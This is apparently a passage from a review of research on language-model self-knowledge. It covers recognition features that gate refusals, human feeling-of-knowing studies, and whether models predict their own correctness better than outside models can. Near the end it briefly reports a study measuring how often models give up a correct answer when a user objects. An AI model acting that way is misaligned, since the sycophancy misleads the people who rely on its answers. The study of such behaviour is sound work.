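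Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the model for several attributes of each, such as a film's director and release date. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got none right, and discarded the rest. They then examined the hidden state at the last token of the entity's name and calculated for each feature how often it was active:

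separation score = (share of known entities with the feature active) − (share of unknown entities with it active)

For instance, a feature active on 80% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75. For features that mark unknown entities, the known share is subtracted from the unknown share. To find general features, the researchers compared each feature's lowest score across the four types of entity and chose the feature with the highest. The scores rose through the early layers and levelled off around layer 9 in the 2-billion-parameter model, so recognition develops in the middle of the network.

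The best "known" feature was active on Michael Jordan, San Francisco and the film *12 Angry Men*, while the best "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "Anthon" and "20 Angry Men". The "unknown" feature also tended to be active on the titles of songs released after the model's training data ended. One extra letter in a name was enough to change which feature was active, so the features aren't just detecting whether a name looks plausible.

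### Steering the model with these features

To find out whether the features affect what the model does, Ferrando and colleagues added a feature's direction *d* to the hidden state while the model was reading the question:

x_new = x + αd

The experiments used the chat version of the model, which sometimes declines to answer, and samples of 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature raised the refusal rate to nearly 100% for every type of entity, while strengthening the "known" feature lowered it slightly. Random features were strengthened by the same amount for comparison. Altering the model's parameters so that no layer could write in the "unknown" direction made refusals much rarer. The larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern more weakly.

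The intervention was strong, with α set so that the added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state. Asked for the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player it did not know, the model answered Berlin when it was not steered. At α = 200 it said that it lacked access to such information, and at 400 that it could find nothing about a player of that name. At 800 it began to discuss a soccer player called Leo Barnhart. The feature clearly can cause refusals, but steering this strong is weaker evidence of how much it contributes to them without intervention.

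The features also affect recall. Attention heads move information between word positions, and some of them carry facts from the subject's name to the position where the answer will appear. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to a known name, and strengthening the "known" feature increased it. Recognition therefore seems to help determine both whether the model retrieves anything and whether it declines to answer.

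In another experiment, the model had to answer yes or no to "Are you sure you know" followed by the name of a player, film, song or city. It leaned toward yes even for unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature on known names pushed it toward no, and strengthening the "known" feature on unknown names pushed it slightly further toward yes. So name recognition influences what the model says it knows. But the question was whether the model knew the entity, which is close to asking whether it recognised the name.

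### Declining to answer as the default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how recognition leads to an answer or a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation made of features, mapped which features influenced which, and tested the map by changing features in the original model.

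The researchers began with a made-up name, Michael Batkin. When the model had to continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". This is reasonable for a text predictor, since a sport nearly always comes next. When a user asked in the chat format which sport he plays, the model apologised and said that it could find no record of him.

According to their account, the refusal happens as follows:

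1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
2. An unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. If the model recognises the name, "known entity" and "known answer" features become active and suppress both groups.
4. With the refusal suppressed, the features that favour a particular answer determine the output.

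The model thus refuses by default, and recognition of the person switches off the refusal. When the model was asked about Michael Jordan, its "can't answer" features were weak or inactive, and it answered "basketball". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features on the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave answers such as "Underspecified".

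This arrangement explains one way a half-familiar name can lead to a made-up answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Several "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they were suppressing the "can't answer" group. When the researchers strongly inhibited the "known" features, the model eventually declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, one of the study's less famous authors. Recognising Karpathy's name had switched off the refusal even though the model could not produce a correct title.

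The circuit is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions worked only when they were very strong. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Still, the results broadly agree with what Ferrando and colleagues found in different models with a different tool.

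### A rival to self-knowledge, or a crude form of it?

A subject may be familiar because the public knows it well or because a model has learned a lot about it. The recognition features seem to reflect the second kind of familiarity. Ferrando and colleagues sorted entities by the model's own successes and failures, without using any measure of fame, so a signal that separates the two groups carries information about what the model has in memory.

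On this reading, familiarity is a simple kind of self-knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues suggest this, though they add that it may be specific to factual recall, and Lindsey and colleagues call the circuits primitive "metacognitive" circuits. Recognition also directs the attention that retrieves facts, so it is closely connected with whether recall will succeed. A person who says "I've never heard of him, so I can't tell you where he was born" is using knowledge of their own memory, even if they only checked whether the name was familiar.

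The sceptic can reply that the "known" feature registers that the model has learned about the subject, whereas the judgement should be about whether it has the particular fact. The feature was active on *12 Angry Men* in the sentence "I just watched the movie 12 Angry Men", which asks for no fact. The hidden state at a name also can't reflect any part of the question that comes after it. The Karpathy case shows the difference between knowing the subject and knowing the fact. The experiments with Gemma did not test this difference, because the labels applied to whole entities and the researchers had discarded those on which the model got exactly one attribute right.

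The signal may also differ little from one model to another. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each trivia question in five large collections of training text, and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the collections. Models trained on different collections will therefore tend to be familiar with the same subjects, and someone could guess many of those subjects from Wikipedia's page views. Familiarity gives a model only a small advantage over other models in predicting its own answers, though whether it does predict them better is a separate question.

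The criteria in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) help to clarify the disagreement. A model's report on its internal state counts as introspective only if it is accurate, depends causally on that state, and does so without relying on text the model has already written. The report must also draw on an internal representation of the state, rather than translate the state directly into words. A report of "I know of this person" that is based on recognition meets the first three criteria fairly well, since steering the features changed the model's yes or no before it had written anything. But a report of "I know which papers this person wrote" can fail the causal criterion, because recognising the name can produce the same report whether or not the model has the titles. It is unsettled whether either report draws on an internal representation of the state.

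Both replies seem right, but about different judgements. Recognition is a crude form of self-knowledge about subjects, but it becomes a rival explanation when someone cites the same judgement as evidence that a model can tell which individual facts it knows. An experiment to decide between these explanations would have to keep the subject fixed and compare facts the model can recall with facts it can't.

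Ferrando and colleagues found some evidence that the judgement reflects more than familiarity, using another feature in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model. They measured it after the end of the question, where the hidden state can reflect the requested fact as well as the name. In ordinary text, the feature was active on statements that something was undisclosed or still under investigation. Among questions the model did not decline, the feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. But the questions covered many different films, songs and cities, so some of that success could have come from recognising the names.

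## The view that knowing is inferred from cues, as in people

Someone can fail to recall a name and still be sure, often rightly, that they know it. Many psychologists have come to think that people infer this from cues, such as how familiar the question is or how much comes to mind when they try to answer it. Fu and colleagues start from this idea in their study of language models.

### Judging a memory that won't come

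Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, introduced the standard experiment. It has three steps, which Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) illustrate with a question about planets:

1. Ask a person a factual question, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system.
2. If they can't recall the answer, ask whether they know it well enough to recognise it.
3. Show them several options, in this case Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter, and see whether they pick the right one.

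Hart ran two such experiments, with 22 and 16 people, and their judgements predicted fairly accurately which answers they would recognise. *How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993) reports that accuracy in later studies was typically above chance but far from perfect. The feeling of knowing resembles P(IK) more than P(True), because the person has no proposed answer to judge. But Hart tested whether people could recognise the answer, whereas P(IK) is about producing it.

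A tip-of-the-tongue state is a strong form of the same feeling, in which the missing word seems about to come. People in this state can often report fragments of the word, though they sometimes find out later that the fragments were unrelated to it.

People can also tell very quickly that they don't know something. In an example from Koriat (1995), someone asked for the phone number of Woody Allen's parents can reply "I have no idea" without trying to remember it. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, found this as puzzling as Hart's result, because people reply before a search of memory could finish.

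In 1981, Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey found that people took longer to reply "don't know" when they had explicitly learned that a fact was unknown than when they had learned nothing about it. This makes sense if people reply at once when nothing in memory matches the question, and otherwise stop to check what they remember. It would be odd if they replied only after searching for the answer and failing, since the explicit statement supplies the correct reply. *Knowing That You Don't Know* (Klin, Guzmán and Levine, 1997) extended this work to stories.

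Nelson and Narens divide metacognitive processes into monitoring and control. An "object level" does the remembering, and a "meta level" keeps a model of how the remembering is going. Monitoring carries information to the meta level, and control sends instructions back. A feeling of knowing is monitoring, while deciding whether to keep searching is control. Nelson and colleagues found that people with a stronger feeling of knowing searched longer before giving up. Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, notes that people spend the most time on the items they are least likely to get right, and can recover some of that time by abandoning very hard items early.

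The distinction between monitoring and control is useful for models too. If it can be predicted from a model's hidden states that its answer will be wrong, but the model answers anyway, its monitoring may be good while its control is poor.

Nelson and Narens also warn against assuming that people's reports are accurate. They compare introspection to a telescope, which an astronomer may look through but an optics researcher examines for distortions. In their early experiments, people studied pairs of numbers and words once and judged which ones they would recognise. Their judgements were nearly the same when they were asked again, but hardly predicted recognition. In a later experiment, the judgements did predict recognition among people who had studied each pair until they could recall it and took the test three weeks later.

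### Direct access or inference from cues

Hart proposed that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an item is in memory, even when they can't retrieve it. Koriat compares this monitor to a computer's disk directory, which lists file names so that a user can check whether a file exists without opening it. Such a monitor would explain both the feeling of knowing and how people can quickly say "don't know". It would also make the judgement independent of retrieval, so someone who wrongly recalls Sydney as the capital of Australia should still have a feeling of knowing that reflects whether Canberra is in memory.

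The main evidence against a directory is that researchers can change people's feeling of knowing without changing what they know, for example by making a question more familiar. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) reviews several experiments that do this. In 1987, Lynne Reder had people judge how common various words were, then asked them general-knowledge questions, some containing those words. People were more inclined to think they knew the answers to the questions containing words they had judged, but they were not correspondingly more likely to recall or recognise those answers.

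In a 1992 study, Reder and Frank Ritter had people decide quickly whether they already knew the answer to an arithmetic problem or would have to work it out. After seeing 25 + 39, people were more likely to claim they knew the answer to 25 × 39, which they had not seen. Janet Metcalfe and colleagues used two lists of word pairs to vary the familiarity of cues and answers separately. Repeating cue words from the first list in the second raised people's feeling of knowing, but repeating answer words did not. This is hard to explain if the feeling comes from detecting the answer.

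Koriat proposed a different cue, accessibility, which is how much information comes to mind when someone tries to remember, and how easily. He argued that people can't tell directly which of this information is right, so wrong information should raise the feeling of knowing too.

To test this, he had thirty students memorise strings of four consonants, such as FKDR. They saw a string for one second, spent 18 seconds naming colours, and then reported as many of its letters as they could. They earned a point for each correct letter but nothing if any letter was wrong, so they had a reason to leave out doubtful ones. They then rated their chances of picking the string out of eight options, and tried to pick it.

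| Letters reported, right or wrong | Mean judgement (0–100) | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7% |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0% |

Among trials with the same number of correct letters, those with more wrong letters had a higher mean judgement in 19 of 20 comparisons, although recognition was usually worse. Two students each reported four wrong letters in one trial because they recalled the string from the previous trial, and their judgements averaged 90. Across all trials, people who reported more wrong letters were generally less confident, but only because they tended to report fewer correct ones.

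The judgement is still usually a good guide, because most of what comes to mind is correct (88.8% of the reported letters in this experiment). Koriat illustrates this with a simple rule of replying Yes if any answer comes to mind and No otherwise. Suppose answers come to mind for 60 of 100 questions, and 53 of them are right. The rule gives a Yes to all 53 questions the person can answer and to only 7 of the other 47. Its success depends on the share of right answers among those that come to mind, not on how many questions the person can answer.

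The rule should therefore fail on questions that mostly bring wrong answers to mind. Koriat had found such a failure in a 1976 study in which people matched English words with words from unrelated languages. On items where most people chose the wrong translation, higher ratings went with lower accuracy.

The students' judgements also predicted recognition no better than a simple count of the letters they reported. Koriat measured this with gamma, a rank correlation:

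γ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of trials that the judgement puts in the right order and D the number that it puts in the wrong order, with ties left out. The average gamma was 0.55 for the judgement, which corresponds to the right order in about 78% of pairs, and 0.58 for the number of letters. The result doesn't rule out an internal monitor, but it leaves little for one to explain.

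### How familiarity and accessibility might combine

Koriat and Levy-Sadot treat familiarity and accessibility as two stages of one process. Familiarity comes first and helps determine whether a person searches memory at all. If they do search, the amount of information that comes to mind also affects their judgement of whether they know the answer.

They came to this through questions such as which US state Yale University is in. None of the Israeli participants who got this question knew the answer, but 42% gave a wrong one, naming at least nine states. Those who gave no answer put their chances of recognising the right one at 45%, when the true figure was 8%. Nobody answered the same question about the College of William and Mary, and participants had little feeling of knowing the answer. Both questions had the same fifty possible answers, but apparently only the familiar name prompted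 people to consider any of them.

Koriat and Levy-Sadot tested the idea with sets of four questions. One set asked who composed the music for *Swan Lake*, who choreographed it, and the same two questions about a less familiar ballet, *The Legend of Joseph*. People can name more composers than choreographers, which should make the right composer harder to pick out. But if accessibility drives the judgement, people should be more confident about the composer, mainly for the familiar ballet.

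The forty participants showed this pattern. The reported statistics imply that having more possible answers raised their judgements by about 12 percentage points when the name in the question was familiar, but by only about 2 points when it was unfamiliar. The questions with more possible answers were also somewhat easier, but this can't explain the pattern, because in a preliminary test the difference in difficulty was larger for the unfamiliar names. In a further experiment, the pattern appeared again when people delayed their judgements but not when they judged immediately, as we would expect if familiarity acts first.

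### What carries over to language models

Fu and colleagues compare human judgements mostly with results from the trained Qwen2.5 model that gave higher judgements of its own knowledge after reading false sentences on the right topic. Those sentences affected the model much as Reder's familiar words affected people, because they made the topic more familiar without helping the model to answer.

Accessibility is harder to test in a model than in a person. A person may find that nothing comes to mind, but a model always produces some answer unless it declines. Fu and colleagues therefore looked at how often the same answer came up. They drew 16 answers to each of 5,000 trivia questions and kept the 1,149 questions on which all 16 were wrong. They defined consistency as the share of the 16 answers that matched the most common one.

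| Consistency of the wrong answers | Questions | Mean score for "I can answer" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 840 | 0.413 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 178 | 0.486 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 71 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 29 | 0.591 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 31 | 0.808 |

Koriat's theory predicts this rise. An answer that the model gives 15 times out of 16 is highly accessible, and accessibility should raise the judgement whether or not the answer is right. It is not obvious why a monitor that detected the correct answer would give a higher score when the model was more consistently wrong.

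Comparing only the lowest and highest groups in the table makes the effect look stronger than it is. The rank correlation is only 0.24, and 89% of the questions are in the two lowest groups, whose mean scores differ by 0.07. The highest group is also small enough for marking errors to matter, and some of its 31 consistent "wrong" answers may be correct but missing from the answer key.

As with the false sentences, Fu and colleagues did not run the test on a matched model without the training, which they acknowledge. The missing control matters a great deal here because the training rewarded the model for predicting its own correctness, and an answer that a model gives consistently is more likely to be right. Any good predictor might learn to use consistency as a cue, even if it worked nothing like human memory.

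Another of their experiments tested whether the judgement becomes more accurate, not just more decisive, as the model sees more of its own reasoning. On 440 competition maths problems, AUROC was 0.60 with the question alone, 0.66 with the first quarter of the reasoning, and 0.91 with all of it. The gap between the mean scores for correct and incorrect solutions also grew, from 0.05 to 0.32. With all of the reasoning, however, the model could inspect a complete solution, which makes the task more like P(True).

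Fu and colleagues also investigated where in the network the judgement forms, using a method called causal tracing:

1. Ask the model whether it can answer a factual question, and record its hidden states and its yes/no judgement.
2. Corrupt the representation of the question's subject, which disrupts the judgement.
3. Put back the original hidden states one layer at a time, and measure how much of the original judgement returns.

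In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the effect was strongest about two-thirds of the way through the network. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it peaked at layer 20 or 21 of 28 under six versions of the prompt. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) had traced factual recall to layers about one-third of the way through.

A late peak fits a judgement based on what the model has retrieved better than a directory checked before retrieval. But the figure for factual recall comes from different models. The late peak might also have little to do with self-knowledge, because a model has to turn whatever it has computed into Yes or No before it replies. Causal tracing of an unrelated yes/no question would help separate these explanations. Fu and colleagues caution that the peak's location depends on the prompt and the intervention, and that it doesn't establish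 a human-like mechanism.

The name-recognition features that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma are a closer parallel to the two-stage theory, because they influence whether the model retrieves facts about a name. Similarly, people seem less likely to search their memory when they don't recognise a name. However, the evidence for early recognition and the evidence for a later judgement come from different models and methods, so treating them as stages of one process is still speculative.

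### Objections to the comparison

One objection is that models have no record of past successes. People learn from years of experience how far they can trust a feeling of familiarity. John Flavell, who helped found the study of metacognition, included people's learned knowledge of their own performance in his theory. A base model has learned to predict text without answering questions and finding out whether it was right, and its parameters don't change between conversations. It is unclear how it would have learned which cues go with being right.

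In *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, Oh and Gobet (2025) use the theories of Flavell and of Nelson and Narens to design a process that they think current models lack. A model would assess the difficulty of a task before starting, choose a strategy, check the result, and use the outcome to improve later assessments. They have not tested the design. They also point out that Flavell did not specify how people acquire this self-knowledge, so his theory doesn't explain how to give it to a model.

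The objection is less damaging to Koriat's theory than to Flavell's. Replying Yes whenever an answer comes to mind requires no record of past results, and it works as long as most accessible information is correct. The objection is also much weaker for models with suitable training. Kadavath and colleagues trained their P(IK) predictors on the model's own marked answers, and Fu and colleagues did much the same, so the labels supplied information about past successes. The model doesn't store these successes individually, but its parameters reflect them. A later update can make this information out of date, and Fu and colleagues found that teaching a model new facts often made its judgements less accurate.

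A deeper objection is that models and people can behave similarly without using a similar process. Fu and colleagues make this point, citing a review by Mark Steyvers and Megan Peters, *Metacognition and uncertainty communication in humans and large language models*. They say their training rewards correct judgements and neither implements nor validates Koriat's account of human cognition. The experiments also differ in an important way, since Koriat's students often had only fragments from an incomplete attempt to remember, whereas the Qwen model produced a full answer every time.

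Models could infer their judgements from cues and still have self-knowledge. Park and colleagues treat such heuristics as a confound, which is fair when the cue comes from the question itself, such as how difficult it looks. But the letters that came to mind in Koriat's experiment depended on each student's own memory, and nobody could have worked them out from the original string. Once a student had reported the letters, an observer could count them and predict about as well as the student whether the student would recognise the string. If a model judges itself in a similar way, any advantage it has over an outside observer should come from cues the observer can't see, and should shrink when the observer sees the model's sampled answers.

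## Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

If a model has privileged knowledge of itself, it should predict its own successes better than an equally able model can. To test this, researchers train both a model and another one on a record of the first model's right and wrong answers, then compare how well the two predict the first model's results on new questions. Both can learn patterns in the record, such as the first model's weakness on opera. If the first model still predicts its own results better, either its internal states contain information that the record doesn't, or it is better at prediction in general.

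Having each model predict both itself and the other helps to separate these explanations. Suppose neither model has privileged knowledge of itself, but model B's AUROC is 0.03 higher than model A's whichever model they are predicting. Then A does 0.03 worse than B at predicting A, B does 0.03 better than A at predicting B, and the average advantage of predicting oneself is zero.

### Two models trained on different text

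Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this test on two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training data. Model A had trained on four copies of a high-quality collection of text, and model B on one copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then trained a P(IK) predictor for each model on that model's trivia results. The models got many of the same questions right, so the informative questions were those that only one could answer.

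| Mean score given by | Only A right (650 questions) | Only B right (826 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor for model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Predictor for model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each predictor favoured the questions its own model could answer, though by only about 0.06, so the scores did not reflect general difficulty alone. This could happen without privileged knowledge, because each predictor had learned from a different record. If the web text had taught B a lot about pop music, B's predictor could learn that B does well on pop music without detecting whether B has any particular fact.

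The second experiment removed this difference by training both models on the same record. When the target was A, predictors built from A and from B did almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.8633 and 0.8631. When the target was B, the predictor built from B did better, with an AUROC of 0.8717 against 0.8460. The average self-advantage was 0.013. Kadavath and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at questions on which the models differed.

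### What the question alone gives away

Seo and colleagues used a much weaker outside model to test how well information from the question alone could predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. They chose sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters that turns a sentence into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, and trained a classifier on these numbers to make the prediction. sBERT has no access to Llama's hidden states and is too small to store many facts.

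On a set of short factual questions called ParaRel, this outside model reached an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.888 for a probe on Llama's own hidden states. Most of the probe's performance was therefore available from the wording of the questions, so the 0.888 alone is not strong evidence of self-knowledge.

Much of the encoder's success came from recognising the subject area. When the researchers divided ParaRel so that no subject area appeared in both the training and test questions, the encoder did little better than chance. The probe also did much worse, but still clearly outperformed the encoder. The researchers made similar changes to other datasets, such as removing questions with only two possible answers.

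| Questions | Text encoder | Probe on Llama-3-8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, separate subject areas | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.13 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.10 |
| HotpotQA, no two-option questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.18 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.15 |
| Explain, separate subject areas | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.07 |

Seo and colleagues treat the difference as a measure of self-awareness:

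self-awareness ≈ AUROC(probe on the model) − AUROC(classifier on the encoder)

The subtraction rests on three assumptions:

- The contributions of question-side and model-side information add up.
- The encoder picks up as much question-side information as Llama does.
- What the encoder happens to know is unrelated to what Llama knows.

The additivity assumption is doubtful because AUROC can't exceed 1. On the original ParaRel, the encoder falls 0.174 short of that maximum, and the probe closes 35% of the gap. With separate subject areas, the encoder falls 0.424 short, and the probe closes 30% of the gap. Seo and colleagues conclude that probes draw more on model-side information when the shortcuts are weaker, but measured as a share of the remaining gap, they draw on it slightly less.

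Such a small encoder also seems unlikely to capture all the information available from the question. It can detect that a question is about film, but probably not that the film is obscure. A larger model could recognize that without any access to Llama. The difference is therefore better treated as a rough upper limit on self-knowledge, since it also includes general knowledge about which facts are hard.

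Another of their results is clearer evidence of model-side information. They told Llama to answer in one word and used only the probabilities of its most likely first tokens as a confidence score. On ParaRel with separate subject areas, this score reached an AUROC of 0.731, slightly better than the probe on the full hidden state. A few probabilities can't encode much about a question's subject, so they probably reflect something about the answer Llama is about to give. But another model's probabilities might have predicted Llama's results just as well, and the subtraction can't test this because it applies only to hidden states.

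### An outsider of equal ability

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, used outside predictors about as capable as the model being predicted. They graded the answers Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B gave to MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They fine-tuned each model to predict, from the question alone, whether a named model would answer correctly. They trained each predictor on roughly 10,000 examples and tested it on about 3,500 new questions.

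Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Accuracy is a poor measure here because Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU right, so always predicting success would have done about as well. Measured by AUROC, both predictors did better than chance, but Llama (0.747) had no advantage over Qwen (0.753). Qwen, however, predicted its own results better than Llama did, with an AUROC of 0.763 compared with 0.732.

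The table compares these results with those for two pairs of smaller models and for Kadavath and colleagues' models. Each figure is the AUROC of the model predicting itself minus the outsider's AUROC.

| Pair | First model as target | Second model as target | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models A and B (trivia) | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B | −0.006 | 0.031 | 0.013 |
| Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 0.025 | −0.007 | 0.009 |
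| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | −0.032 | 0.042 | 0.005 |

All four averages are positive, which may indicate a small self-advantage. But they are much smaller than the larger differences within each pair, and without margins of error they could be noise. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness, though "little" seems the safer claim.

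When the predictors also saw the answer, the stronger model had a large advantage. Qwen judged Llama's answers with an AUROC of 0.875, while Llama scored 0.788 on its own answers. Qwen knows more of the right answers, which helps it judge whether an answer is true. In a comparison of five models not trained for the task, Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five, and it did worse on its own answers (0.794) than on those of any other model (0.819 to 0.844).

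If predicting correctness doesn't depend on access to the target model, one predictor should work for many models. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models at once, along with each model's name. This predictor judged whether Qwen3-8B's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers. It also did better on Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight, than a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini alone (0.876 against 0.853).

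The general predictor learned from about eight times as many marked answers, which could explain its lead even if self-knowledge exists. The result shows that other models' records are very useful, perhaps because much of the information in them applies to all the models. Xiao and colleagues trained a version of the predictor that saw only the question and the chosen option. When they removed the target model's name from its training, its AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847, so it was mostly using this shared information. Companies that want to know which answers to trust may therefore do better with a general predictor than by asking each model about itself.

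### Questions on which the models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues also find that outside models usually predict a model's correctness as well as the model itself does on ordinary test sets, but they argue that such tests can hide privileged knowledge. Any two of their three models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. An outside model with a perfect signal about its own success and no information about the target would therefore be right about 80% of the time if it predicted that the target would do as it does. Two models with excellent self-knowledge could then appear to have none, because each one's knowledge of itself also predicts the other's success.

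To get around this, Ashuach and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the last token of the question. Each probe predicted whether one target model would answer correctly, using either that model's own states or another model's. The other models also included an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers and doesn't answer questions.

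On the full factual test sets, Gemma was the only model whose own states predicted it better than the best other model's states did, by about 0.02 AUROC. For Llama and Qwen, the difference ranged from −0.012 to 0.002. Gemma's states were usually also the best at predicting the other two models, so its lead may reflect richer representations in general.

The researchers then compared the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, the target's own states did better than the other model's in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets, and every difference was statistically significant. On two sets of maths problems, the target's own states gave no consistent advantage.

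They describe the factual advantage as about 5%, but this is not a difference in AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the model's own states make up:

share = (AUROC from own states − AUROC from outsider) / (1 − AUROC from outsider)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, a difference of 0.034 gives a share of 6.8%, which implies that the outsider scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own states about 0.53. The privileged signal was consistent but very weak across the nine combinations, with differences from 0.015 to 0.034 and scores of only about 0.50 to 0.57 for the models' own states. These figures are averages over layers. With the best layers, and a larger Qwen model added to the outsiders, the differences ranged from 0.030 to 0.081.

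### Why the probes did not train on the disagreements

Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all the questions and used the disagreements only to test them. On a disputed question, the target is right exactly when the outsider is wrong. A probe trained only on such questions could use the outsider's states to predict whether the outsider will succeed, then predict the opposite for the target. Its predictions about the target would then rely only on information about the outsider.

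However, this choice may exaggerate how much the target's states reveal about the target. Over all the questions, a probe on the outsider's states learns that the target usually succeeds or fails along with the outsider. This rule is always wrong on disputed questions, so any information in those states about the outsider's own success pushes the probe toward the wrong prediction. Part of the target's advantage may come from this handicap. The handicap itself requires some private signal in the outsider, so the experiment still supports the existence of such signals. The embedding model should be less affected because it has no answers of its own, and probes on the targets' own states outperform it too.

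### Why facts might differ from maths

The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers, became reliably positive about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, and grew from there. Ashuach and colleagues think this reflects the retrieval of facts, which depends on what each model happened to learn. The difficulty of a maths problem may depend more on its structure, which any capable model can detect. The maths result is much firmer for the MATH dataset, which had over 2,500 disputed problems for each pair of models, than for GSM1K, which had only 142 to 216.

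Even for factual questions, most of the signal was not private. The researchers replaced each question with a sentence that listed only its names and nouns, then trained new probes on the target's states. These probes kept 54% of the original probes' advantage over chance on Mintaka and about 75% on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. A model can use this information without knowing what the question asks, which fits the view that the judgement largely reflects familiarity with the subject. On GSM1K, the new probes did no better than chance, since words such as "savings account" reveal little about how hard a maths problem is.

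### How the results fit together

The size of the outsider seems to explain most of the difference between Seo and colleagues' results and the later ones. On Mintaka, Llama-3-8B's own states beat the tiny text encoder by about 0.10 AUROC. Ashuach and colleagues tested the closely related Llama-3.1-8B on the same dataset and found a lead of only 0.002 over the best outsider of similar size. The two studies used different kinds of probe, but most of what the subtraction measures as self-awareness is probably general knowledge about which questions are hard.

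Xiao and colleagues' results are also compatible with a small private signal. They tested predictors on complete sets of questions, where agreement between models can hide such a signal, and MMLU mixes factual recall with reasoning. MMLU questions also have four options, so a model sometimes guesses correctly, and knowledge of its own memory wouldn't help it predict which guesses will be right.

Kadavath and colleagues also looked at disputed trivia questions, and found that one model had an advantage in predicting itself but the other did not. More importantly, Ashuach and colleagues showed that a probe can find private information in a model's states, but not that the model uses this information when it judges itself. Kumaran and colleagues showed that Gemma uses an internal estimate when it states its confidence, but they didn't test whether an outsider could have produced the same estimate.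 To establish that a model's report draws on privileged knowledge, an experiment would need to show, on disputed questions, that the model uses an internal estimate and that an outsider could not have produced it.

Another way to control for difficulty is to compare two answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this for models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Once question difficulty was taken into account, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to predictions of correctness across different questions. They still separated right answers from wrong ones to the same question, which difficulty can't explain. But an outside model that read the same partial reasoning might be able to separate them too.

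### Predicting behaviour instead of correctness

Researchers have used the same comparison to ask whether models can introspect. Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues, in *Looking Inward* (2024), define introspection as knowledge that comes from a model's internal states. They found that a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did better than a second model fine-tuned to predict the first, and took this as evidence of privileged access. Siyuan Song and colleagues defend a similar requirement in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), under which an accurate self-report isn't introspection if an outsider could have made it equally well.

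Lindsey describes a reply to Binder and colleagues, which holds that models are better at predicting models that resemble them. Every model resembles itself most, so it should predict itself best even without special access to its own workings. Researchers who tested this found that models predicted themselves no better than similarity would explain. Lindsey thinks that models do have privileged access to the concepts they have learned, but that these results don't show explicit awareness of how they process information. The same caution applies to the factual signal in Ashuach and colleagues' probes.

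In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested twelve models on nine kinds of behaviour, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects. Each model predicted how often it would show each behaviour under different conditions. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their actual behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But it was 0.28 when the researchers asked them about capable AI agents in general, so asking a model about itself gave no advantage.

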